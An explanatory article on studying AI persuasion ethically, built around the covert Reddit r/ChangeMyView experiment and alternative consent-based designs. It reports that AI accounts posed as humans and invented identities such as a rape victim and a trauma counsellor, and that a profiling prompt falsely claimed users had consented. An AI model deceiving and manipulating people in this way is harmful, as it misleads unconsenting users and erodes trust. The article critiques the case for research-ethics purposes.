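# Measuring how persuasive AI is without deceiving people who never agreed to take part

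## The Reddit experiment and the designs that could replace it

AI persuasion is a change in someone's attitude, belief or behaviour caused by text or conversation from an AI system. Researchers study it mainly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and mainly on people who know they are in a study. They recruit paid participants online, show them an AI-written argument or let them talk with a chatbot, and ask for their opinion before and after. The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* summarises early studies as finding that language models persuade about as well as people do, and in some cases better.

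A covert field test is an experiment on people in their ordinary surroundings, done without their knowledge. Its appeal is ecological validity, which means that the study's setting, participants and outcome are close to the real situation it is meant to describe. Such tests are older than chatbots. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, Facebook drew criticism in 2014 for secretly altering thousands of users' news feeds to see how positive and negative posts affected their moods. The best-known covert test of AI persuasion ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on Reddit, a site of user-run discussion forums. A team with links to the University of Zurich, whose members have never made their names public, ran the test and described it in *Can AI Change Your View?*

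### The forum and its deltas

The team chose r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million members. Members post an opinion, give their reasons and invite others to argue against it. The rules require every direct reply to challenge or question at least one part of the view, while comments further down the thread may agree with it. If a comment leads the original poster to reconsider, the poster awards its writer a delta (∆).

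In one example the researchers give, a poster argued that schools should pay more to teachers of subjects that are hard to staff. One reply objected that unequal pay would set physics teachers against English teachers and steer pupils towards the subjects the school seemed to value most. The poster thanked the writer for raising points they had ignored, and gave a delta.

This arrangement is convenient for persuasion researchers. In each thread, many people try to change one poster's view. The delta links a reported change of mind to one comment, and the poster awards it without a researcher having to ask.

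### Three kinds of AI reply

The researchers ran accounts that looked like those of ordinary members, and software randomly assigned each post to one of three groups, or arms, that received different kinds of AI reply. In the generic arm, the language models were given only the post's title and text. In the personalised arm, they were also given the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's Reddit history. In the community-aligned arm, the team used a model fine-tuned (trained further) on comments that had earned deltas before the experiment began, so that it would pick up the forum's style and unwritten norms.

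Each reply went through the same pipeline:

1. A filter, built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search, removed posts that no one could answer without knowledge of events after December 2023, because the oldest of the models had no training data from later than that.
2. A randomiser assigned each remaining post to an arm, and kept the arms balanced by topic and by how hard the post was to read.
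3. In the personalised arm only, a profiling model went through the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred the five attributes.
4. The models drafted 16 candidate replies. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote them in the generic and personalised arms, and the fine-tuned version of GPT-4o wrote them in the community-aligned arm.
5. Another language model judged the candidates in a knock-out tournament, which for 16 drafts means 15 comparisons over four rounds.
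6. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, centred on about 15 minutes and never shorter than 10 or longer than 180.

A member of the team also read the comments to check for harmful content. Because of steps 4 and 5, the experiment tested the draft that a model ranked best out of 16. This matters when comparing the results with other work, since a single unselected reply from the same models might do worse.

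### The reported rates

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers excluded posts that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478. On those posts, they report that the following shares of comments earned a delta.

| Source of the comment | Delta rate | 95% interval | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 99th | 98th |
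| Generic AI | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 98th | 96th |
| Community-aligned AI | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 88th | 75th |
| Human members | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 | | |

The 95% interval is the range of underlying rates that fits the data reasonably well. The percentile columns compare each arm with individual regular users and experts. Regular users had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, and experts were regular users who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

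If the three arms were about equal in size, each had some 160 posts, and the personalised replies received about 29 deltas, the generic ones about 27 and the community-aligned ones about 14. Profiling posters, the most intrusive part of the design, therefore came with about two extra deltas, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gap between the personalised and generic arms and the human rate of 0.03 is far too wide to be due to chance, but it could have causes other than a difference in persuasiveness.

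The researchers add that no forum member said they suspected AI had written the comments. Reddit, however, told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that it had identified most of the accounts before the team revealed the experiment.

None of the posters had agreed to take part. They learned of the experiment in April 2025, when the forum's moderators announced it in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The moderators objected that the forum bans undisclosed AI content and that the researchers had asked no one's permission. They also listed invented identities that the accounts had used, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

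### Comparison, control and consent

Two ideas from experimental method explain which of the Zurich numbers to trust, and the first is randomised comparison. Suppose the personalised replies had all gone to posts about films and the generic ones to posts about abortion. People probably give up an opinion about a film more easily, so the researchers could not have attributed a difference in deltas to personalisation. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, including those no one thought to record. The team also balanced the arms on topic and readability, so two of the most likely differences evened out in this sample and not only on average.

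The second idea is the control group, a set of participants who receive no treatment or a neutral substitute. It shows how much change would have happened anyway. If 10 in 100 people change their minds after reading an argument, and 6 in 100 do so after reading about something unrelated, the argument accounts for 4 of the 10. The Zurich experiment had no control group. Its human baseline was comments that members had written on their own, so randomisation supports the comparisons among the three AI arms but not the comparison between AI and people.

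Informed consent is agreement to take part in a study, given after hearing what it involves. In *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, Trott presents it as one of several principles that researchers adopted to prevent a repeat of past abuses, such as Nazi doctors' experiments on prisoners. A study can fail to obtain it by not telling people enough or by not getting their agreement.

Participants can sometimes consent to a study that involves deception, meaning that researchers withhold or misstate something about it. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, misinformation researchers whose views Swissinfo reports, point out that people shown false news stories behave differently if they are told beforehand that the stories may be false. Some researchers therefore describe such a study as one about news consumption in general and explain its real purpose at the end. Murphy and Greene say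 participants must still know from the start that they are taking part in research, explicitly agree to the use of their data, and come to no harm. In a stricter variant, authorised deception, participants agree beforehand that the researchers will withhold or misstate some facts until the study is over.

The Zurich team exceeded all of these limits except, in its own view, the one about harm. It concealed the study itself. Its prompt for the profiling model, reproduced in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, included the false statement that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

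Debriefing is a conversation or message after a study in which researchers explain what they did and why to the participants. It completes the consent that participants gave earlier. When people learn only afterward that they were in an experiment, "post-hoc disclosure" is a better term, because they gave no earlier consent to complete.

Universities usually require an ethics committee to review experiments on people before they start, but such review is less common for research that only reads public posts. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study that found only 13.9% of the Reddit-based papers it examined mentioned a review board or anything similar. The Zurich project did go to a committee, but its case shows how little a review can settle.

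### How the case stands

In April 2024 the team applied to the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences with a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. Only one of its four studies, the Reddit one, involved AI bots. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules in full. The advice was not binding, and the researchers told participants nothing until the experiment was over and knowingly broke the forum's rules. *Can AI Change Your View?* states that the committee had approved the study. The moderators also say that the team had permission for arguments based on people's values, and switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without going back to the committee.

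The university has given more than one account of its role. It first told the moderators that it had investigated and had formally warned the principal investigator. It also said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. Within days it promised a further investigation. It later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and had begun the experiment only after leaving, so the researchers were responsible, not the university.

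The researchers at first defended the experiment by saying the subject was too important to leave unstudied. They then apologised, decided not to publish and, as Research Live reports, permanently stopped using the data. They also took the abstract offline, but Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* has a copy, which remains the main source for the delta rates. The figure of "three to six times" the human rate therefore comes from an unpublished summary whose data outsiders cannot check.

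Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation. As of October 2026, no outcome of the legal demands or the university's inquiry appears to have become public.

Since the experiment, the ethics committee has said it would review such projects more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. After the backlash, Reddit started planning checks that its users are human, according to Social Media Today. On 25 March 2026 it set out a policy under which permitted automated accounts carry an "[App]" label and Reddit verifies selected accounts as human, as PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes. A team that repeated the Zurich design today would be using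 the kind of account that Reddit now looks for.

### Designs that avoid a covert test

Researchers have several other ways to get at the same question, and one study can combine more than one of them.

- Archival evaluation scores AI-written replies against debates that have already taken place, without posting anything to the people in them; the moderators pointed out that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had tested its models in this way on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView.
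- In a conversation experiment with informed participants, people agree to take part, discuss a topic with an AI system or a person, and report their view before and after.
- Partial blinding withholds one fact, such as whether the partner is an AI, from people who know that they are in a study.
- A simulated forum gives consenting participants a working imitation of a discussion site, on which the researchers control what appears.
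- A field experiment with community-level consent takes place on a real forum after the community or its moderators have given permission, which is distinct from the consent of each member.
- Telling people afterwards, as a debriefing or as post-hoc disclosure, gives them the facts and can give them a say over their data, but it cannot supply an agreement that no one asked for.
- A consented follow-up returns to participants days or months later, with their permission, to find out whether the change in their view has lasted.

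## Testing the claim that only covert experiments are realistic

The Zurich researchers gave a scientific reason for keeping their experiment secret. They told forum members that consent-based experiments "lack ecological validity" because they cannot show how people behave when "unaware of persuasive attempts", as the targets of bad actors are (quoted in Ho 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). Anyone who plans a covert field test will probably rely on the same reasoning.

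### The argument as a set of premises

At its strongest, the argument has five premises.

1. Most studies of AI persuasion recruit crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. They know that researchers are observing them, and they read or debate in an artificial setting that leaves out much of what affects people's opinions in ordinary life.
2. These conditions change how people respond to an argument, by an unknown amount.
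3. People who use AI to manipulate others will not ask for permission, so their targets will not know what is happening.
4. The effect on those targets is what platforms, governments and the public need to know.
5. No study with consenting participants can reproduce the targets' ignorance, because asking for consent ends it.

Defenders of covert testing conclude that only an experiment on people who do not know about it can measure the effect that matters. They have a good answer to a critic who might suggest running a study with consent and then correcting for the difference consent makes. The correction requires knowing how large that difference is, and measuring it seems to require the covert study.

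Few people would dispute the argument's description of existing studies or its point about malicious users. Its weak step is the claim that people who consent to a study can't be unaware in the relevant way, because "unaware" can mean three things. A person may not know that someone is trying to persuade them, that the persuader is an AI system, or that researchers are recording the result. Consent conflicts directly only with the third. With partial blinding, people who have agreed to a study may still not know that the persuader is an AI system, and with authorised deception they may not even know that someone is trying to persuade them.

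The argument for covert testing is also stronger when someone needs the absolute size of an effect than when they need to compare two persuaders. Suppose that, in a study with consent, an AI system moves opinions by 10 points on an attitude scale from 0 to 100 and a human persuader moves them by 6. If both effects are half as large outside the study, the study overstated both but correctly found that the AI system was more persuasive. The comparison is unreliable, however, if the study conditions help one persuader more than the other.

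### What "ecological validity" means

*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes three requirements for ecological validity in social media research. The setting should reflect real platforms and real user behaviour, the outcome should be what the researchers wanted to know about, not a stand-in such as a stated intention, and the participants should represent the users of interest. The case for covert testing is mostly about the setting and whether participants know they are being studied. It has much less to do with the outcome, and a study on a real platform can still measure the wrong thing.

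Psychologists have argued for decades about the term "ecological validity". Egon Brunswik, who coined it in the 1940s, used it for how reliably a cue that reaches the senses, such as an image on the retina, indicates an object in the world, measured as a correlation. He used a separate term, representative design, for sampling situations as carefully as researchers sample people, so that an experiment's results apply to a defined set of real conditions. In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) trace how later writers merged the two ideas. They conclude that the popular concept is too vague to settle whether a result generalises, and that researchers often use it to dismiss experiments without saying which definition they mean.

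The later definitions differ in ways that affect the Zurich case. Mark Schmuckler proposed judging a study by its stimuli, its task or response, and its research context, a list that leaves out who takes part. Urie Bronfenbrenner asked whether the environment participants experience has the properties the investigator supposes. By his test, a laboratory can be fully valid. A strange room is suitable for studying how small children react to a strange place, but not how they behave at home. A persuasion study with consent would pass if the participants really experienced the situation the researcher meant to study, such as a conversation with someone they took to be human.

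The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science does not object to the change in the meaning of "ecological validity", but it criticizes researchers for using the term either as a "checkbox" to approve their own work or as a "cudgel" against other people's. *Can AI Change Your View?* comes close to doing both, since it faults earlier studies for poor ecological validity and then treats a real forum as the remedy.

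Holleman and colleagues recommend that researchers name the particular situation they want to learn about instead of appealing to the real world in general. AI persuasion happens in several situations. An influence campaign may run fake accounts that reply to people who never asked for a debate. A voter may ask a chatbot which party has the better housing policy, knowing that it is an AI. A charity may ask for donations through a chatbot that is labeled as one. A covert test resembles the first situation in some respects but misrepresents the other two, because in those the person knows about the AI.

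### Six differences that researchers can check separately

Once researchers have specified the situation they want to describe, they can judge how realistic a study is by listing how it differs from that situation. A study with consent that aims to describe covert influence on a forum differs in six ways: who takes part, the setting, whether participants know they are in a study, whether they know their partner may be AI, whether they are paid to pay attention, and the outcome measured. Researchers can vary most of these one at a time while holding the others constant, and so estimate the gap between the study and the forum without a covert test.

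Crowdworkers may differ from forum users in age, politics or experience of surveys, but this matters only if those traits change how people respond to persuasion. Researchers can test this by running the same experiment on two samples, such as a paid panel and unpaid volunteers from a forum, and comparing effects among groups within each sample. If the effect varies between groups, they can reweight the results to match the population of interest. Suppose an argument moves people under 40 by 8 percentage points and older people by 4. The average effect would be 7 points in a panel where 75% are under 40, but 5.6 points in a population where 40% are. Reweighting works only for measured traits, and it cannot bring in people who refuse every invitation to a study. A covert test has the advantage of reaching those people.

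A typical experiment exposes each participant to one persuader, whereas a persuader on r/ChangeMyView competes with many other commenters. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments, uses an archive of the forum's threads from 2013 to 2015, in which the average post drew about 50 comments. Researchers can test the effect of this competition by randomly assigning consenting participants to read the same AI reply either alone or among rival replies on an imitation forum. If the reply has 30% less effect among rivals, that difference is an estimate of how much testing it alone exaggerates its effect.

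Participants who know they are in a study may guess what the researcher hopes to find and adjust their answers, which psychologists call a demand effect. Some may try to help and others may resist, so the error can go in either direction. Researchers can test for this by telling randomly chosen participants different things about the study's purpose and comparing their answers, as experimenters have done for several kinds of survey. This measures the effect of guessing the purpose, but not the effect of knowing that there is a study. No design with consent can remove that knowledge completely, but researchers can make it less prominent, for example by having people agree that something they read over the next three months may be part of a study.

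To test whether knowing that the partner may be AI changes how persuasive it is, researchers tell some participants that their partner is AI, tell others nothing, and compare the results. All the participants have agreed to take part, so the comparison separates the effect of the AI label from the effect of being studied. A covert test cannot do this when it does not tell people about either.

A paid participant usually has to read the message, while a person scrolling through a forum can ignore it. The effect in ordinary life is roughly the share of people who read the message multiplied by its effect on those who do. If an argument moves readers by 10 percentage points and one in five people reads it, the average effect is 2 points. Researchers need both numbers, so they can let participants skip the message, record how many read it, and compare that share with reading rates outside studies.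 Payment probably makes persuasion look stronger than it is, so in this respect the usual study with consent is more likely to overstate the danger than understate it.

Most studies ask people for their opinion immediately after the conversation, and an answer on a scale may not lead to any later action. Researchers can measure both attitudes and costly actions in the same research programme. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) does this with recruited participants. It measures attitude change against an active control, a chat with an AI system about a non-political topic, and also compares AI with professional political canvassers at raising real money for charity.

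Testing each difference between studies with consent and real life separately can miss interactions between them. For instance, the AI label may matter more to people who also know that researchers are watching. An experiment that varies several differences at once can detect interactions among those, but not how they interact with knowing about the study, because every participant knows. This limit is a valid reason for covert testing, but it is much narrower than the claim that studies with consent cannot show what happens in real life.

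### What the Zurich experiment gained and lost

By the same standard, the Zurich experiment had several strengths that studies with consent usually lack. It ran on a working forum with competing replies, and the posters were unpaid and did not know about the study or the AI.

The forum's users knew that people would try to persuade them, since that is what the forum is for. The researchers said they needed secrecy because consent prevents people from being "unaware of persuasive attempts", but their own participants already expected such attempts. In their message to the moderators, which Retraction Watch reproduces, they called the experiment "an ethical scenario, where people ask for arguments against views they hold". Because its users ask for arguments, the forum is a poor model of an influence campaign, whose targets have not asked for anything and may resent the attempt. People who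 invite disagreement are probably easier to persuade than people who do not, and they have more reason to read the replies carefully. The experiment therefore did not test whether people believe a persuasive message they did not ask for or scroll past it.

The researchers also could not confirm that every poster was a person. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), who analysed an archive of the AI comments in *How Far Did They Go?*, note that forum members raised this objection. A study that recruits its participants can check who they are.

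The experiment measured persuasion by counting deltas, but a delta doesn't always mean that the poster changed their mind. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of the forum's older threads, distinguishes three reasons for giving one: the poster abandons the original view, revises or qualifies it, or concedes some good points without fully changing their mind. The poster on teachers' pay, for instance, gave a delta without saying that the policy was wrong. Posters also award deltas publicly, on a forum that values open-mindedness, so some may do it out of politeness. Others may change their minds later without coming back to say so. Because the experiment did not measure opinions before or after the exchange, nobody can convert a delta rate into points on an attitude scale.

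### The human baseline

The 2.7% human baseline comes from members who chose which posts to answer, when to answer and how much effort to put in. Software assigned posts to the AI accounts, which usually replied soon after publication with the best of 16 drafts. The researchers say their results held when they allowed for the time between a post and its comments, but they give no figures.

Competition also lowers the human rate. In the *ARGUS* archive, 11,643 deltas went to 1,017,724 comments, or 1.1%, although the average post produced 0.57 deltas. A typical comment fails partly because about fifty others are competing for the same poster's agreement. An AI reply has the same competition, but it is posted early and represents a whole condition of the experiment, while the human average includes late replies and comments written in a few seconds. The Zurich team reduced this problem by counting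 only direct replies to the poster. They also credited a human reply if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion beneath it, which raises the human rate. It is unclear whether they credited AI replies the same way.

The AI comments also differed from human ones in content. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label 1,532 of them and checked samples of the labels by hand. About 43% claimed an identity or experience for the writer, such as a profession or a trauma, and 75% appealed to outside sources. In earlier studies of the forum, most human counterarguments made no claim to authority, though Jaidka and Ahmed have not yet compared human and AI replies within the same threads. If the AI replies did persuade more people, the false identities may be part of the reason. Testing replies that lie is reasonable, since real manipulators would lie too, but the experiment had no group of AI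 replies without invented identities. It therefore cannot show how much of any effect came from lying and how much from the quality of the arguments. The archive cannot separate the two either, because it does not record which arm each comment belonged to.

A sounder comparison would randomly assign each post to get a reply from either an AI or a skilled member who had agreed to write for the study, with the same timing for both. The forum's moderators, who say they have helped more than a dozen research teams, would have to agree to it.

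### The deleted posts

The largest problem with the reported numbers is that the team left out 583 of the 1,061 posts (55%) because they had since disappeared from the forum. Condom-Tibau and colleagues list deletions among the platform changes that can distort an experiment's measurements. Here the posts disappeared after the AI had replied, so the result of the exchange could have affected which posts remained.

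A made-up example shows how this can inflate a rate. Suppose AI replies persuade 20 of 200 posters, or 10%. Only 20% of the persuaded posters delete their posts, since most of them enjoyed the discussion, but 60% of the unpersuaded delete theirs, some because the replies irritated them. That leaves 16 persuaded posters and 72 unpersuaded ones, so a researcher who counts only surviving posts would report 16 out of 88, or 18%, instead of 10%. The bias could also run the other way, if people who had changed their minds deleted their posts because their old opinions embarrassed them.

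Researchers usually guard against bias from dropouts by analysing every unit in the group it was assigned to, including those that drop out. The Zurich abstract does not give the number of deltas in each arm, but if the three arms were of equal size, they earned about 29, 27 and 14, or 70 in total. That is 14.6% of the 478 surviving posts, roughly the average of the three reported rates, but only 6.6% of all 1,061 posts.

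The lower figure counts every deleted post as a failure, the least favourable assumption for the AI. Which figure to compare with the human baseline depends on how the team handled deleted posts in that baseline, which they do not report. If they left deleted posts out of both calculations, 14.6% against 2.7% is a consistent comparison, although the selection may still distort it. If the human rate includes comments on posts that were later deleted, the AI rate should include them too, and it then falls from more than five times the human rate to about two and a half times.

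Deletions also weaken the comparisons between the randomised arms. The clearest difference was between the generic and the community-aligned replies. Randomisation made those two groups of posts alike at the start, but they stayed alike only if posters deleted at similar rates and for similar reasons in both arms. The abstract does not report deletions by arm.

### Why press reports give 137 deltas

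The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, alongside the 18% and 17% rates from the abstract. The first two figures give a rate of only 7.7% because the 137 deltas cover everything the accounts posted, while the abstract counts only AI replies to the 478 posts that survived. The 137 figure comes from a message in which the researchers defended their comments as well received by the forum. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of a 404 Media article, quotes that message.

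| Deltas counted | Divided by | Rate | Multiple of the 2.7% human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70, on surviving posts | 478 surviving posts | 14.6% | 5.4 |
| About 70, on surviving posts | 1,061 posts in the experiment | 6.6% | 2.4 |
| 137, on all comments | 1,783 comments | 7.7% | 2.8 |
| 137, on all comments | 1,061 posts in the experiment | 12.9% | 4.8 |

The last row is an upper bound because it assumes that all 67 deltas missing from the abstract's analysis went to replies on the 583 deleted posts. If 137 is a full count of the deltas, the rate for all 1,061 posts is between 6.6% and 12.9%. It is probably below 12.9%, because the accounts also commented outside those posts and some of the 67 deltas may have come from there.

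Jaidka and Ahmed's archive gives some idea of what the other comments were. Its 1,532 comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so hardly any are second replies in the same discussion. Most of the extra comments must have been on posts outside the abstract's 1,061, and the archive spans five Reddit forums. Some may date from after the analysis, since the researchers wrote the abstract while the experiment was still running. Others may come from accounts that Reddit had shadow-banned, hiding their comments from everyone else without telling the account holders. According to Ho, Reddit did this to 21 of the team's 34 accounts within the first two weeks. A hidden comment cannot persuade anyone, so counting those comments would make the AI look less persuasive than it was. The researchers have not published an explanation of how the 1,783 comments, the 1,061 posts and the 478 surviving posts relate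 to each other.

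## Choosing the outcome, the comparison and the sample size

The Zurich team chose to measure persuasion in deltas, and much of the doubt about its results comes from that choice. Researchers who have their participants' consent have more options, because they can ask participants questions and give them tasks. They also have to decide what to compare the AI with and how many participants they need to tell a real difference from chance.

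### Four ways to decide that someone was persuaded

The cheapest method is to show people a text and ask how persuasive it is. Tests on archived threads usually rely on these ratings, often reported as a percentile among human replies, because the original posters never see the AI's replies. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that readers may rate a message as very persuasive without changing their own view.

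Ratings can favour the less persuasive of two messages, even when people who rate a message highly also tend to change their views more. Researchers sometimes cite that tendency to defend ratings, but it describes differences between readers, not between messages. Suppose three readers rate message A at 80, 70 and 60 out of 100, and their attitudes move by 8, 7 and 6 points. Three other readers rate message B at 75, 65 and 55, and their attitudes move by 10, 9 and 8 points. In both groups, the readers who gave higher ratings moved further. Yet A has the higher average rating, 70 against 65, and B has the larger average effect, 9 points against 7.

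Most experiments with informed participants compare attitudes before and after the attempt to persuade them. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2020) found that when people are instead asked afterwards whether they changed their minds, they often answer by stating what they think now. For example, in a 2017 poll about Roy Moore, a candidate for the US Senate in Alabama, 29% of voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct made them more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock think these voters meant that they supported him anyway. In their experiments, people exaggerated the change much less if they could first say how strongly they held the opinion.

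Before-and-after answers avoid this problem, though demand effects can still bias them and a change in attitude may not lead to any action. A delta resembles the question that Graham and Coppock criticise, since the poster reports a change. They studied surveys, not forums, but a poster who already half agreed with a comment might award a delta for the same reason. Deltas also cannot show that a reply pushed posters away from its position. If a reply moves 10 posters in 100 towards its position and another 10 equally far away, the delta rate could be 10% although the average change in attitude is zero.

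The fourth method is to see whether people will give up money, effort or privacy. In Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, participants took an online quiz for a reward while a persuader argued for a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded more of them than human persuaders with incentives to succeed did. It made the quiz takers more accurate when it argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones. Because a quiz has correct answers, researchers can measure the harm that deception does. But people probably care less about a quiz answer than about a political opinion.

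### An experiment with real petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of how AI persuasion affects political behaviour, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. They recruited 14,779 UK adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and obtained their informed consent. They ran one experiment in September 2025 and another in March 2026, and some people took part in both.

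Software randomly assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and animal welfare. About 80% of participants then chatted with an AI system instructed to get them to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The rest chatted with an AI system about something neutral, such as recycling or antibiotics. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

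Afterwards, participants could open the petition's website and sign by entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive updates from the campaign. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant finished every step. They also measured support for the petition before and after on a 7-point scale, and they debriefed everyone at the end. The signatures went to the campaigns, so the experiment had effects outside the study, and anyone designing a similar one should raise this with an ethics committee.

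In September, people who had talked with the persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those in the control group. They also gave the campaign's organisation a 4.9-point larger share of their bonus payment, and were 11.3 points more likely to refuse when the researchers offered to send the money to another charity. They clicked a button to raise money 2.3 more times, out of a possible 100, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

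The March experiment used newer models and compared eight persuasion strategies. The AI raised signing by 19.7 points and the share of people who directed a small donation to the campaign's organisation by 6.1 points. Every strategy increased signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. The most effective was a combined prompt that let the model choose among all the others.

The researchers then asked whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also got the most people to act. In September they combined five models with three kinds of prompt to make 15 versions. Across these, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect positive correlation. Across the eight strategies in March it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

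Taken alone, these correlations are weak evidence because each is based on very few points. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.05 across 15 points runs from about -0.5 to 0.5, and for 0.18 across eight points from about -0.6 to 0.8. Random error in each estimate also pulls the observed correlation towards zero. The data make it unlikely that attitudes and behaviour change closely together, but they do not show that the two are unrelated.

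A more direct comparison of prompts supports the researchers' conclusion better. In September, a prompt that told the AI to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a list of 200. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) Its effect on signing was no larger, at 12 percentage points compared with 13 for the random prompts. In March, the same prompt was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures, so a researcher who had measured only attitudes would have picked it as the most dangerous strategy.

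Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and mobilising people are different tasks. In exploratory analyses, effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, while effects on signing were concentrated among those who did. If a chat leads a supporter to sign without changing their opinion, an attitude scale would not detect the effect.

Older research points the other way. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared effects within 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message and found the messages' relative effectiveness "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The two findings may be compatible, since several strategies in the petition experiment were designed to prompt an action rather than win an argument. AI's lead over people also seems to hold for both attitudes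 and behaviour. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI beat professional canvassers at both changing attitudes and raising donations, although the researchers gave it a different prompt for each task. A team that can measure only one outcome should therefore choose the one its conclusion is about. If it measures attitudes, it should not claim to know which strategy would produce the most signatures or votes.

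The petition experiment measured a real outcome without testing people covertly, but its setting was not fully natural. Participants were paid to talk to the AI, and the researchers doubt that anyone could easily get the same attention from people elsewhere. Signing a petition also takes little effort compared with, say, getting vaccinated.

### What to compare the AI with

The measured effect of a conversation depends on what the control group does. If the control group receives no message, the effect includes any change caused merely by spending ten minutes typing to a friendly chatbot. An active control, such as a neutral chat, removes that part of the effect.

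Comparing a conversation with static text shows how much the conversation adds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes experiments in which some UK participants chatted with a model and others read a 200-word message that the model had written. For GPT-4o, conversation moved opinion by 2.94 percentage points more than the message did, an increase of 41%. This implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. The conversation's effect is therefore about 10 points when compared with a control group, but about 3 when compared with the same model's written message.

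Comparisons with people vary even more, because "human" can mean a crowdworker with no preparation or a professional with weeks to prepare. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes several kinds of human persuader, and its results show how much the comparison depends on the choice of persuader. The figures are points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Comparison | Its own effect, against a neutral chat | AI's lead over it |
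|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat with an AI | 0 | about 12.9 |
| Ordinary crowdworkers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Crowdworkers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's effect is about the same in every row, but its lead over elite debaters is little more than a third of its lead over a neutral chat. When the researchers coached the debaters, the gap shrank to 4.1 points. When they also limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. That last comparison is more informative about the quality of each message, while the comparison with the unrestricted AI is closer to what people would encounter in a chatbot.

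Averaging studies without looking at their comparisons can be misleading. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders, 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour. The search covered studies up to May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some studies tested conversations and others single messages, and their outcomes included attitude change, intentions, quiz answers and ratings of how effective a message seemed. About three quarters of the variation among the results reflected real differences between studies, not chance, so the average describes none of them well.

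A designer can choose the comparison by asking what would happen without the AI. A platform worried that an influence campaign will replace paid writers with AI needs to compare the AI with paid writers. If the campaign could not afford writers, the alternative is no message, so the neutral chat is the closer comparison.

### How many people the study needs

A sample-size calculation starts from the smallest difference the researcher wants to be able to detect. Two conventions set how cautious it is. With a 5% significance level, a study of two equally persuasive treatments would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. With 80% power, a study has an 80% chance of detecting the chosen difference if it exists. For two groups of equal size and an outcome on a scale, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

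n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ d²

where SD is the standard deviation of the answers, d is the difference to detect, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80%.

Suppose a study aims to detect a difference of 3 percentage points, and the standard deviation is 27 points. Both numbers are illustrative, and a real study should take its standard deviation from a pilot. The formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 729 ÷ 9, or about 1,270 people per group.

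Asking participants about their attitudes beforehand can greatly reduce the required sample, because much of the spread in the final answers comes from differences that existed before the study. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, also an illustrative figure, the required sample shrinks to 0.36 (1 - 0.8²) of its original size, or about 457 people per group. This only works if the researcher uses the earlier answers in the analysis.

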